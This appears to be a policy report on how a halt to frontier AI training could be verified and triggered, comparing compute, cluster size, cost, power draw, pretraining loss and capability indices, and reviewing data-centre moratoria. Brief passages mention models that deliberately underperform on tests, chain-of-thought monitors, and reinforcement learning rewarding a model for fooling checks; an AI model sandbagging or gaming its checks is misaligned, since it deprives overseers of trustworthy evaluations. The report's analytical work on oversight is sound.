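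Inspectors could also ask for a log of the work and rerun parts of it to check that the recorded data and code turn each saved checkpoint into the next. If 5 percent of the log is false, rerunning 60 pieces chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece. The developer could still leave a forbidden run out of the log, so inspectors must also account for all the time the chips were running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes such protocols as still needing research.

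The most direct method would be a tamper-resistant meter on every chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record operations, but its designers meant them to find faults, not to catch a dishonest owner. A more secure design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and erases its secret keys if someone breaks in. Nobody has publicly shown a working prototype. Development would take the leading chip companies 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years.

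Another option is to make forbidden training impractical. Scher describes dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 64 chips, with only slow connections between the groups. Running a finished model requires little data exchange between groups, but a large training run requires a great deal. Al Ramiah and colleagues include such limits among their measures but question how long they will stay useful, because newer training methods need far less communication. These methods might eventually let a developer spread a run over many small sites, each below the registration limit, although it is unclear whether models trained this way can match the best ones.

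Some of this technology may be unnecessary if inspectors can watch developers directly. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could question employees, read internal messages and code, and see every job the company submits to its chips. Most of these records already exist, since companies log their experiments and many record employees' screens to produce training data.

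If neither people nor machines can provide enough assurance, Barnett suggests that a state could disconnect its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This is easy to check, but the state would lose everything it was using the chips for.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Everything so far depends on inspectors knowing that a site exists. Scher and colleagues would combine satellite images, electricity records, intelligence work and whistleblower reports to find sites that inspectors don't know about. A country could also demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place it suspects, as states can under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

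Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can spot data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly by their large cooling equipment. That figure is based on one public study. Software in the study found every site above this size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

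The table shows how long a cluster of each of these sizes would take to exceed three possible limits at the speed assumed in MIRI's draft. The times are for a site that nobody is trying to conceal.

| Undeclared cluster (H100-equivalents) | Chance of finding it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very low | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
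| 1,000 | Low | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Good | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

A violator would need to hide about 100 chips to exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP within four months, and about 10,000 chips to exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

A government that tries to hide a site is much more likely to avoid detection. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection this way, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites than public research suggests. The search would also get easier over time if every new chip went to a monitored site, because inspectors would only have to look for chips that existed when the agreement began.

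### One company, one country or a rival state

Checking a cooperative company is feasible today. An auditor would need its training records, its chip inventory and permission to question staff. Many developers rent their chips, so the auditor could compare their figures with the cloud provider's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use, even without such access. Remaining disputes would mostly be about which operations count toward the limit.

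To check every company in a country, the government would need the legal power to demand reports from all of them. Cloud providers would have to verify their customers' identities and share information, since a developer could otherwise split a training run between several providers. Officials would also need to inspect private data centres and look for unregistered ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that existing tools are good enough for national reporting and licensing rules. A halt needs more certainty than a reporting rule, but a government can search buildings and prosecute people on its own territory. Its authority ends at the border. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that US conditions on sales of Nvidia's H200 are hard to audit or enforce once the chips are in China.

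Checking a rival state's compliance is far harder, because its government may be the one breaking the rules. Inspectors would need access to sites, including military ones, that doesn't depend on the government's goodwill. Barnett points out that even an honest government might be unable to prove that a secret base contains no AI chips without revealing what else is there. Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material, which gives off radiation.

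The tools that would most help rivals verify a limit are among the least developed. Physical inspection is ready, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that on-chip meters, secure training logs and built-in off-switches need more research. If chip companies started work at the end of 2026, secure meters could be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The same study guesses that between 2032 and 2036 chipmaking may become too dispersed to give governments the leverage they need. It suggests aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, since no design can stop a state with a specialised laboratory from tampering with them. Attacking thousands of chips one by one would be impractical, so it considers a flaw planted during manufacturing the more serious threat.

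A rival may also distrust the monitoring equipment. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that it could track and remotely disable its chips (Fortune, 2025). Because the chips are American, China would have good reason to want its own experts to examine any meter inside them.

AI Frontiers argues that the two countries needn't wait for better technology. It points out that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases to count warheads for more than two decades, and says AI companies would be easier to monitor because they already record so much. It answers the objection about trade secrets by arguing that foreign spies can steal them anyway. It makes a good case that inspectors could verify what happens inside declared companies. For secret projects, though, it relies on chip accounting, satellite images and electricity data, which work much better for large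 sites than for the thousand chips that could break a 10^24 limit.

### Would a capability limit be easier to check?

To check a limit on capabilities, inspectors would need access to the models, including unreleased ones. Both sides would have to agree on the tests and on how much post-training and inference compute to use, since these affect the score. A developer could show the inspectors a weaker model than its best, or one that deliberately does badly on the tests.

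China already requires companies to register and test their models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and the United States is designing tests for cyberattack ability. But the American tests are classified, so Chinese officials couldn't repeat them. Sharing the tests would let developers train their models to pass them, and might reveal which attacks each country fears most.

Rival countries could check a compute limit more easily than a capability limit. The United States and China count FLOPs in the same way, and inspectors can often establish, without seeing the model, that a cluster was too small to break the limit. Breaking the limit on a large scale also requires thousands of expensive chips, which come from a handful of factories. By contrast, a company could break a capability limit by improving an existing model, then hide the result on a portable drive.

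A capability limit would still require tracking chips, because inspectors can't test a model they don't know exists. They would have to search for secret training sites as well as test models.

When a company cooperates, compute limits have less of an advantage over capability limits in ease of verification. METR has already tested companies' models and examined internal evidence at Anthropic, and inspectors with access to a whole lab could measure how much a model improved during post-training. They could then enforce limits on both compute and capabilities. In a rival state, compute limits remain easier to verify mainly for training runs large enough to need a site that inspectors can find.

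## Would cluster size, parameter count, cost or power draw work better?

On its own, none of these four measures would make a better halt trigger than training compute. Cluster size and power draw don't show how much training a developer has done, parameter count leaves out the training data, and a limit in dollars loosens whenever chips get cheaper. The four do look simpler to check, because an inspector could read them off a delivery list, a model file, an invoice or an electricity meter. Training compute can't be observed directly, so inspectors have to calculate it from chips and hours, and a government that hides its chips can hide the total too.

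### One training run in chips, dollars and megawatts

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. An Nvidia H100 has a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, a single chip would need

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 70 million hours. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 of these chips. If each one rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. Counting its share of the server, the network and the cooling, each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site needs about 41 megawatts.

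These figures change with the hardware. Nvidia's B200, which data centres have been installing since 2025, peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. The table assumes that a B200 draws 2 kilowatts in all, rents for $4 an hour and also runs at 40 percent utilisation.

| Chip and number format | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Cost |
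|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | 29,000 | 41 MW | $140 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | 13,000 | 26 MW | $124 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 15 million | 6,400 | 13 MW | $62 million |

The number of operations is the same in every row, but the power falls by two-thirds and the cost by more than half. Rental prices change with demand, so the dollar figures are the least certain.

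The drift matters more when a government limits power or cost instead of compute. If it had set a limit of 41 megawatts to stop runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a site at that limit using B200s with 8-bit numbers could execute about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Better algorithms would weaken the limit further, as they would any limit on training compute.

A halt trigger should be knowable before training, checkable by outsiders, stable over time and closely tied to capability. The table compares the four alternatives with training compute.

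| Measure | Knowable in advance | Checkable from outside | Stable over time | Tied to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly, from chips and hours | Loosens as algorithms improve | Roughly |
| Cluster size | Yes | Yes, for large sites | The same, if measured as computing speed | Weakly, because it leaves out training time |
| Parameter count | Yes | Only with access to the model | Loosens as small models improve | Weakly, because it leaves out training data |
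| Training cost | Roughly | Only with access to accounts | Also loosens as chips get cheaper | Roughly, at a given date |
| Power draw | Yes | Yes, for large sites | Also loosens as chips use less energy | Very weakly |

### Cluster size

The size of a cluster limits how fast a developer can train, but the total compute also depends on how long the cluster runs, so half as many chips can complete the same run in twice the time.

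President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required companies to report large training runs and large clusters. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster just below that speed, at 40 percent utilisation, would take 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a training run. A company could therefore train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. This mattered little under the order, because the model itself had to be reported, but a halt that relied on cluster size alone would have no second check.

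Patience does have limits, though. Suppose a developer has a fixed cluster and wants the best possible model in T years. It can start at once, or wait w years for better methods and train for the time that remains. If algorithms become r times as efficient each year, the effective compute at the end is proportional to

r^w × (T − w).

This is greatest when the remaining training time, T − w, equals 1 ÷ ln(r) years. That is about 11 months if algorithmic progress is 3× a year, and about 5 months if it is 10× a year. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later. A cluster limit therefore restricts total training more than it first seems to, because very long runs miss out on better methods.

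The calculation assumes that a developer can't improve its methods during a run, but developers can change the data or add new training stages partway through, which makes long runs more attractive. Long runs also become more attractive when algorithmic research slows, so the more a halt slows research, the more a violator with a small cluster gains from a long secret run. If algorithms improved 1.9× a year, the rate Forethought calculated for small training runs, the best length for a run would rise to about 19 months.

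A cluster limit would also stop activity unrelated to training. Heim and Koessler point out that the reporting rule for clusters applied to anyone who merely possessed equipment that can run models as well as train them. A company that serves hundreds of millions of users may need tens of thousands of chips for inference. If a large cluster alone triggered a halt, the company would have to shut down or break up a service that posed no new danger.

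Splitting up the cluster would also be an obvious way around the limit. A rule needs to define when chips in neighbouring buildings, or in two cities with a fast connection between them, count as one cluster. A broad definition would cover ordinary cloud regions, while a narrow one would let a developer avoid the limit by training across several sites.

These problems are much smaller when a cluster limit supports a training limit, as it does in MIRI's draft. The cluster limit then determines which owners must accept monitoring, and inspectors can let a large cluster run as long as nobody uses it for forbidden training.

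### Parameter count

A developer chooses the parameter count before training begins, so it is at least as easy to know in advance as compute. But it doesn't indicate how much training the model will get.

Under the 6ND rule, a model with 100 billion parameters takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train if its developer follows the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Training the same model on 300 trillion tokens, roughly all the text in the world by the estimate Caputo cited, would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A limit of 100 billion parameters would apply equally to both models, although the second takes 150 times as much compute.

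Parameter count can also rank a weaker model above a stronger one. DeepMind's Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and took the same compute to train, but it did worse on most tasks. A parameter limit set between their sizes would have blocked Gopher and allowed the more capable Chinchilla.

It is still reasonable to argue for a parameter limit because, at least in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, it sets a minimum loss however long a developer trains, which a cluster limit does not. The formula includes a term, A/N^α, that depends only on the number of parameters, N, so with N fixed, more data can't bring the loss below E + A/N^α. But this minimum holds only for the methods and data behind the formula. Small models have improved greatly since 2022, and users can give them tools or more time to reason.

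Parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is two-thirds larger than the Meta model by total parameters but less than a tenth of its size by active parameters, and its training took about a twelfth of the compute.

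A limit on total parameters would push developers away from mixture-of-experts models and toward dense models, which can use far more compute within the same limit. A limit on active parameters would let them add as many experts as they liked. Developers could get around either limit by passing each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters.

Parameter count is also harder for outsiders to check than training compute. Anyone can count the parameters of an openly released model, but most leading companies keep their counts secret, and cloud billing records don't show them. Inspectors would need access to the model file, which is far easier to hide than a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

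### Training cost

Two American bills paired their compute thresholds with a cost test. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have estimated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation.

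New York's legislature used the same two figures in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) explains that the bill valued compute at published cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed" by the developer. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reports that a "large developer" had to have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

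A reader of Mowshowitz's post noticed that the word "and" created a loophole. A model that took more than 10^26 operations but cost $99 million would be exempt, and the loophole would grow as hardware became cheaper. Under the table's assumptions, a 10^26 run in 16-bit numbers takes 31 million B200-hours. The law would have covered that model only if the price was above about $3.24 an hour, which would bring the cost to more than $100 million.

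Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments removed the $100 million cost test for models and the rule on distilled models, and replaced the test of total spending with the current revenue test. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model by compute alone, as California's SB 53 already did.

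Revenue is easier to audit than the cost of a training run, and it shows which companies can afford extra paperwork. But it would be useless as a halt trigger because it describes the company, not the model. A start-up with rich investors and no revenue could train any model without triggering a halt.

#### Why a limit in dollars loosens

As chips get cheaper, more small developers can reach 10^26 FLOP, and a cost threshold keeps them exempt. This can be an advantage when the threshold is used to filter which developers are regulated. But if it is used to trigger a halt, cheaper chips let everyone train larger models without crossing it.

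At $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP after 2.1 years and 7 × 10^26 after seven. If algorithmic progress also makes training 3× more efficient each year, the effective compute that $100 million buys grows about 4.2-fold a year, or about 18-fold in two years.

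A government could lower the dollar limit each year as chips get cheaper. But it would then be using prices to work out how much compute to allow, and setting a compute limit would be more direct.

#### Whose price?

The cost of the same run also depends on the accounting. Buying the 29,000 H100s for the example run, instead of renting them, would cost about $900 million at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, which is implied by MIRI's figure for a 16-chip cluster. If the developer spreads that over four years and charges 100 days of it to the run, the chips account for $62 million. Electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about $8 million.

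The run therefore costs $70 million by this method, $140 million at cloud prices, and $900 million if the developer counts the whole purchase. Heim and Koessler also estimate about $70 million for a 10^26 run. A $100 million limit would permit the run under the first method and forbid it under the other two.

Both bills avoided much of this problem by using cloud prices even for companies that own their chips. But a cloud price exists only for chips that someone rents out, as Google does with the AI chips it designs. A company that designed a chip only for its own use would have to use the price of a comparable chip, and it would have an incentive to pick a cheap one. Large customers also rarely pay the published price, because they get discounts for long contracts and bulk orders.

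A law with a cost threshold would have to say which costs count. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for less than half of what companies spend on research and development compute. Including experiments and failed runs could therefore more than double the measured cost, and including staff and data would raise it further.

A cost threshold would be even harder to use in an international agreement. Governments can subsidise chips, electricity and cloud services within their own borders, so the same run could cost far less in one country than in another. A threshold based on operations avoids this problem because the United States and China count operations in the same way.

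### Power draw

Large data centres need a grid connection and often environmental permits, so officials may know a site's planned power draw long before any chips arrive. Once the site is running, the utility meters its electricity use. A site that draws tens of megawatts also needs substations and cooling equipment that are hard to hide.

Plenty of information about power demand is already available. By May 2026, companies had asked New York's grid operator to connect data centres with a combined demand of nearly 12 gigawatts, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). That would power about 290 copies of the example run at once. But the requests don't show how much of the electricity would go to training, to inference, or to ordinary work such as storing files and streaming video.

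Detailed records of power use over time might help inspectors recognise a training run, whereas a permit shows only the maximum a site may draw and a monthly bill only its total use.

Power draw is also a poor trigger at the scale of the strictest proposals. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster MIRI would leave unregistered, draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as a common type of street charger for electric cars. A thousand H100s, enough to exceed MIRI's training limit within a month, draw about 1.4 megawatts, which would not be unusual for a hospital or factory. A power threshold low enough to cover that cluster would also cover a huge number of buildings that have nothing to do with AI.

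Politicians have proposed much higher thresholds, between 20 and 50 megawatts. A 20-megawatt site could hold about 14,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two days and 10^26 FLOP in about 205 days. With B200s and 8-bit numbers, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 64 days. A company could therefore stay just below 20 megawatts and still exceed every compute threshold in current law.

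### Proposals to stop building data centres

Power thresholds have nevertheless come closer than compute thresholds to stopping anything. In December 2025, more than 200 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders also called for one. Since then, a bill in Congress and two measures in New York have set specific thresholds.

| Measure | Threshold | What stops | Stated aims | Status, early December 2026 |
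|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | More than 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling, or any site used for AI "at scale" | Building and upgrading AI data centres nationwide | AI safety, jobs, electricity bills, environment | Neither chamber has passed it |
| New York Executive Order 62 | 50 MW or more | Certain state environmental permits | Electricity bills, grid, water, air | In force since 14 July 2026 |
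| New York legislature's bill | 20 MW or more | Permits from the state's environmental department, for a year | Electricity and water costs, land, pollution | Passed, on its way to the governor |

#### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Only the federal bill is partly about the dangers of AI itself. Sanders introduced it in the Senate in March 2026, and his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training and cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out".

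The bill includes a test of equipment density meant to separate AI from other computing. It covers sites above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or that use liquid cooling. Two standard eight-H100 servers together draw about 20 kilowatts, and racks of newer AI chips draw several times more. An operator could avoid this test by spreading air-cooled servers over more racks. But the bill also covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its power draw. This closes the gap but makes the bill's coverage less certain, because the bill doesn't define "at scale".

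The bill would ban upgrades as well as new buildings. This matters for a limit based on power, because an operator could otherwise replace old chips with more efficient ones and get far more computing from the same grid connection. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to build abroad instead.

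The moratorium contains nothing that would stop a training run. It would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release and ensure that workers share in the economic gains. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, and let nearby communities reject them. Pre-release approval is the condition most relevant to AI risk, but it would come after training, when a dangerous model might already exist. And since Congress can change its own laws, a later majority could settle the dispute over electricity and lift the moratorium without requiring any safety review.

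That is a real possibility, because many supporters care mainly about local harms. Food & Water Watch's petition to Congress backs the bill because of electricity prices, water use, pollution and climate change. At a press conference on 17 November, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke of high energy prices, a strained grid and dirty air and water, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026).

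The bill's prospects have improved but remain poor. In March, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by PBS). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June (her office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A week later, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that the House Energy and Commerce Committee would soon vote on energy rules for data centres but was not considering a moratorium.

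In November, the Democrats won control of both chambers. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on that committee, supports a national moratorium, and so does Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee. But the current bill lapses when the new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could also veto it.

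#### New York's pause

New York was the first state to impose a statewide pause on data centres. Governor Hochul said they threatened to raise utility bills and deplete natural resources, according to an Associated Press story on ABC7 San Francisco, *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). These concerns have little to do with what AI models can do.

Her moratorium also does not stop every project. It suspends discretionary state environmental permits, so a project that needs only local approval can go ahead, as can one whose state application was complete by 14 July. Hochul has said the pause will last about a year, but Foley notes that the order sets no deadline. The pause ends when the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and local communities.

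New York's order exempts certain university research sites and facilities for biomedical research, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Those exemptions make sense for a policy about electricity bills, but a policy about AI risk would have reason to look closely at biomedical computing, since specialised biological models may be dangerous with relatively little training.

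The legislature's bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10642*, has a lower threshold and would make large data centres pay for the grid and water upgrades they require. It would also require a detailed environmental study covering topics such as noise, farmland and electronic waste, but not the models that the data centres train. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that the bill was on its way to Hochul on 2 December.

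Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* that lawmakers in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres by July. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Most of the restrictions in force come from towns and counties, and these can hardly limit AI training because a developer can move the project to the next county.

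#### How far would a building freeze restrain training?

A national freeze would leave existing data centres running, and they already hold enough chips for much larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. A tenth of them, at 40 percent utilisation, could perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, ten times the compute of the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026.

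No single company could easily gather that many chips for one run, and most of the chips are being used to serve customers. A freeze on new buildings would force companies to choose between training new models and running existing ones, and the choice would become harder as demand grew. That could slow the growth of the largest runs after a few years. But a company that expected a new model to put it far ahead of its rivals might divert chips from its customers, and the freeze would not prevent that.

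## Would pretraining loss or a capability index be a better trigger?

Effective compute, pretraining loss and capability indices fall between the raw inputs to training and tests for dangerous abilities. All three reflect improvements in a developer's methods, which a count of chips, dollars or operations does not. None would work well as the only halt trigger. Effective compute depends on an efficiency estimate that nobody can make precisely, pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, and a capability index can only score a model that already exists. Loss would be most useful for stopping a pretraining run partway, and an index for deciding whether the next run may begin.

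### Effective compute

In principle, a limit on effective compute corrects for algorithmic progress. If training methods become twice as efficient, developers may use only half as many operations, and the best model anyone can train under the limit stays about the same. But someone has to decide how much more efficient the methods have become, and estimates range from about 2× to 60× a year.

Suppose a treaty allows 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, measured by the methods of the year it takes effect. Three years later, a developer plans a run of 10^24 FLOP.

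| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Gain over three years | Effective compute of the planned run | Largest run allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 8 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3× | 27× | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10× | 1,000× | 10^27 | 10^22 FLOP |

The run is legal at the lowest rate and a hundred times over the limit at the highest.

More research would narrow the range, but efficiency is also hard to express as one number. Patel and Han trained their models on different datasets, so they could not fairly compare their losses on one fixed text. They used benchmark scores instead, which added noise. They also think the 3.7-fold gain they measured for model design understates its value, because newer designs mainly helped by making much larger runs possible, a benefit that an efficiency figure from small runs leaves out.

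The developer also knows its own methods best, and under a limit it would benefit from understating their efficiency. When AI companies used effective compute to schedule tests, an error made a test happen too early or too late, but with a halt trigger the same error could wrongly allow or block the training of a model.

### Loss and perplexity

Loss needs no estimate of efficiency, because it measures the result of pretraining directly. A tester gives the model text that it has not seen before and records the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

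loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T,

where T is the number of tokens the model had to predict. Perplexity is e^loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 10 percent, then "like" 50 percent and "chocolate" 16 percent. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.83. The loss is their average, 1.61, and the perplexity is e^1.61, or 5. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens.

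A developer can forecast a run's pretraining loss from smaller runs and measure it at every checkpoint. A rule could therefore require the run to stop once its loss fell to a set value, before any post-training.

### What did Pachocki propose?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a limit of this kind on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes pretraining as building a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, from a very large body of data, and other methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that this produces. If that is right, new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and loss is a natural quantity to limit.

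Pachocki called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Companies would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The limit would therefore trigger a halt that ends when oversight is good enough, and companies would then agree on the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki left the number and the milestone to a future industry standard, and several OpenAI employees quickly stressed that the company wasn't making a specific proposal.

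Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 alongside the proposal. The table gives the main figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the perplexity calculated from each loss.

| Loss | Perplexity | Model or expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
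| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the faster rate and nearly three years at the slower one. Negotiators who set a limit at 0.70 would therefore have little idea whether it would stop anyone soon.

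The fast rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know that it is true. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

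### The weaknesses Pachocki names

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki's post names four problems with limiting pretraining loss. Loss is hard to compare between companies, and it leaves out advances made after pretraining. It is also detached from evaluations that people can act on. A government can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Pachocki also doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

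The remaining problem is that nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach, which is E in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, so the same fall in loss could be a huge advance or a modest one. If this floor is 0.65, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than half of the removable loss. If the floor is 0.40, it removes only a sixth.

### How much does loss miss?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

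As evidence for the first drawback, Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's capability index. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.90 would have let OpenAI train o1 and o3 but not GPT-4.5, which scores lower than both on the capability index. Anthropic's models show a smaller mismatch between loss and capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

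The scores published in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, put all seven models in the same order as Anthropic's index. The two rankings aren't fully independent, since Anthropic's index includes public data from Epoch AI.

Trends over time also suggest that loss misses capability gains. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Loss also doesn't reflect the gains from longer thinking, because a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

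Someone who favours a loss limit could reply that reinforcement learning needs a good pretrained model, so limiting pretraining eventually limits reinforcement learning too. Larsen and colleagues say it is unclear how far this is true. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for companies to reach a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. Such a system could then probably help to build even smarter ones despite the limit. A loss limit would eventually hold back post-training if today's models are not good enough, but if they are, it could fail to prevent what most worries its supporters.

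Kaplan worries about pushing companies towards reinforcement learning because it could be the more dangerous way to make progress. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results, so it can also reward the model for fooling whatever checks those results.

### Can companies compare their losses?

Each company's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, follows its own rules. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token.

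Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that sum to 120 for each model. The first company's tokenizer splits the passage into 120 tokens and the second's splits it into 150, so their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80. With a limit at 0.90, only the second company would have to stop.

The arithmetic is easy to fix by measuring loss per character instead of per token. If the passage has 500 characters, both models have a loss of 0.24. OpenAI employees told critics that adjusting for tokenizers wasn't hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily make a shared dataset for testing every company's models. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves, according to Kaplan. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and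 Mowshowitz mentions a concern that its chart doesn't correct for this.

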